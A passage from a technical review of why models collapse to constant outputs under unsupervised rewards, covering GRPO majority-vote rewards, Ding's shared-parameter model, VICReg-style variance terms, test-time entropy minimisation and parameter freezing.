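The penalty for dissenting answers also grows as more answers agree. *JURY-RL* (2026) analyses this for GRPO, a common training method that subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If 31 of 32 answers agree, each of them scores +0.18, while the dissenting answer scores −5.57, whether or not it is correct.

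These results explain how a model becomes certain of its answer to each question, but not why it would give the same answer to different questions. In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) proposes an explanation based on shared parameters. This explanation also accounts for the finding in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that training was stable with up to 128 problems but consistently went wrong with 512 or more.

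In Ding's model, each problem has two possible answers, and the difference between their scores is

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv.

The parameter uᵢ affects only problem i, while v affects all problems, and λ sets the strength of v's effect. At first, half the problems favour one answer and half the other, so their pushes on v cancel out. If chance upsets this balance slightly, the imbalance grows as long as the model is undecided about most problems. With three sampled answers per problem, the model counts as undecided when each answer has a probability between 0.21 and 0.79. Once the problems leave this range, they resist the common push.

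The outcome therefore depends on which process is faster. With N problems, each uᵢ receives 1/N of the training signal, so the individual problems take longer to settle when N is large. The shared parameter receives the signal from all of them, so a larger N does not slow its growth. In Ding's simulations, collapse occurred when λ²NG exceeded about 2.6, where G is larger the less confident the model is at the start. If the favoured answers begin with a probability of 0.62, G is 0.51 and the critical number of problems is about 500 for λ = 0.1 and 130 for λ = 0.2.

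This is the same mechanism as a growing bias in the last layer of a classifier, except that v can stand for anything that shifts all the answers together. Ding's simplified model predicts no collapse when every problem starts with a confidence above 0.79, but Luz de Araujo and Roth's sentiment model had an average confidence of 0.97 on the suite before it collapsed. The mismatch could be because their loss differs from a majority reward, or because some of the texts may have had much lower confidence. Ding also points out that real networks can become unstable as training changes how strongly the problems affect each other.

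Susceptibility also varies between language models. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), every model except Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B eventually failed during prolonged training on rewards for majority agreement or for confidence. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B remained stable only with majority votes on mathematics problems, and it collapsed after about 200 steps when the reward was its own confidence.

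### Rewarding variety across a batch

A constant classifier can be detected in any batch of different texts, because its predictions don't vary. *VICReg* (Bardes, Ponce and LeCun, 2021) applies this idea in a training loss for Siamese networks. The loss has three terms. The first penalises the distance between the outputs for two versions of an image. The second, the variance term, penalises each component of the output vector whose standard deviation across the batch is below 1. The third, the covariance term, discourages components from carrying the same information.

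When the output is constant, the distance between the two versions is zero, but the variance term is almost at its maximum. With the weights Bardes and colleagues used, the total loss is 49.5.

They tested four versions of their network and measured ImageNet accuracy in the same way as Chen and He:

| Terms in the loss | Result in the four versions |
|---|---|
| Agreement only | All collapsed |
| Agreement and variance | 56.2–57.5% |
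| Agreement, variance and covariance | 67.3–68.7% |

The variance term also prevented collapse in SimSiam without its predictor, which collapsed with the stop-gradient alone but reached 56.8% when the variance term was added. This is strong evidence that rewarding variety can prevent constant outputs. *Variance-Covariance Regularization Improves Representation Learning* (2023) applies the variance and covariance terms to networks trained on labelled data, but leaves out the agreement term, so it doesn't show whether the other two terms would prevent a classifier from collapsing during invariance training.

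A natural measure of variety in a classifier's predictions is the entropy of the average prediction in a batch. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual predictions gives an estimate of the mutual information between the text and the predicted label. With two labels, this estimate is zero for any constant classifier and 0.693 for one that confidently gives each label to half the texts. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) lists maximising mutual information as one alternative to minimising entropy.

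However, it is easier to reward varied outputs than correct ones. There are 252 ways to label ten tweets as five positive and five negative, and all of them get the same reward for variety. VICReg doesn't have this problem because a later classifier can learn from labels what the outputs mean, but a sentiment classifier has to label each tweet correctly from the start.

The reward also depends on the labels being about equally common. If 90% of the tweets to an airline are complaints, a perfect classifier scores only 0.325, and training would push it to label some complaints as positive. Opposite biases can also cancel out when a batch combines different kinds of text, as they would for Luz de Araujo and Roth's collapsed model. The developer would therefore have to calculate the reward separately for each kind of text.

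Ding tested a similar bonus in simulations and in a small Transformer. A large enough bonus kept the model from drifting towards a single answer. In the Transformer, though, the instability moved to another pattern shared by many problems. This pattern left the overall mix of answers balanced but was unrelated to the task, so the bonus did not preserve accuracy.

### Freezing part of the model

Freezing weights limits which ones training can use to reach the constant solution, but doesn't remove that solution. Linear probing trains only the last layer, which can still produce a constant output, but the frozen encoder can't develop new features that separate template sentences from Wikipedia passages.

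This may be why linear probing kept an exact match of 84.05% on SQuAD after training on the suite alone. It also kept 86.2% accuracy on film reviews, about four points more than plain training. However, the models learned less from the suite. Their pass rates on new suite cases, inferred from their combined scores, were 70 to 76%, compared with about 97% for plain training with the two-stage mixture. Freezing the encoder only at the start did not prevent collapse in reading comprehension, where exact match fell to 1.15% after the researchers fine-tuned the whole network.

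Other studies show that a model can collapse even if most of it is frozen. *Tent* (2020), an early method of test-time entropy minimisation, changes only the scale and offset parameters of an image classifier's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a suitable range. *Tent* notes that minimising entropy on a single image has a trivial solution, which is to give one class all the probability, so it minimises the average entropy over a batch instead. But that average is also zero if the model assigns every image to the same class with full confidence. *COME* (2024) found that models adapted this way tended to become overconfident and give one class an extremely high probability.

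To prevent collapse, two successors to *Tent*, EATA and SAR, update the model only on examples with low entropy. SAR also looks for solutions where small changes in the weights barely affect the entropy. *COME* tried filtering out high-entropy examples and concluded that the entropy objective itself was the problem.

Freezing is more effective if it targets exactly the parameters that shift all the answers together. Ding changed the output layer of the small Transformer so that it could no longer shift every answer in the same direction, and the model stopped collapsing. Restoring this shared direction brought the collapse back. In a large language model, many combinations of weights could shift the answers together, so a developer would not know which ones to freeze. Sadanandan and Behzadan's medical model may have collapsed even though they trained only small modules in its middle layers.
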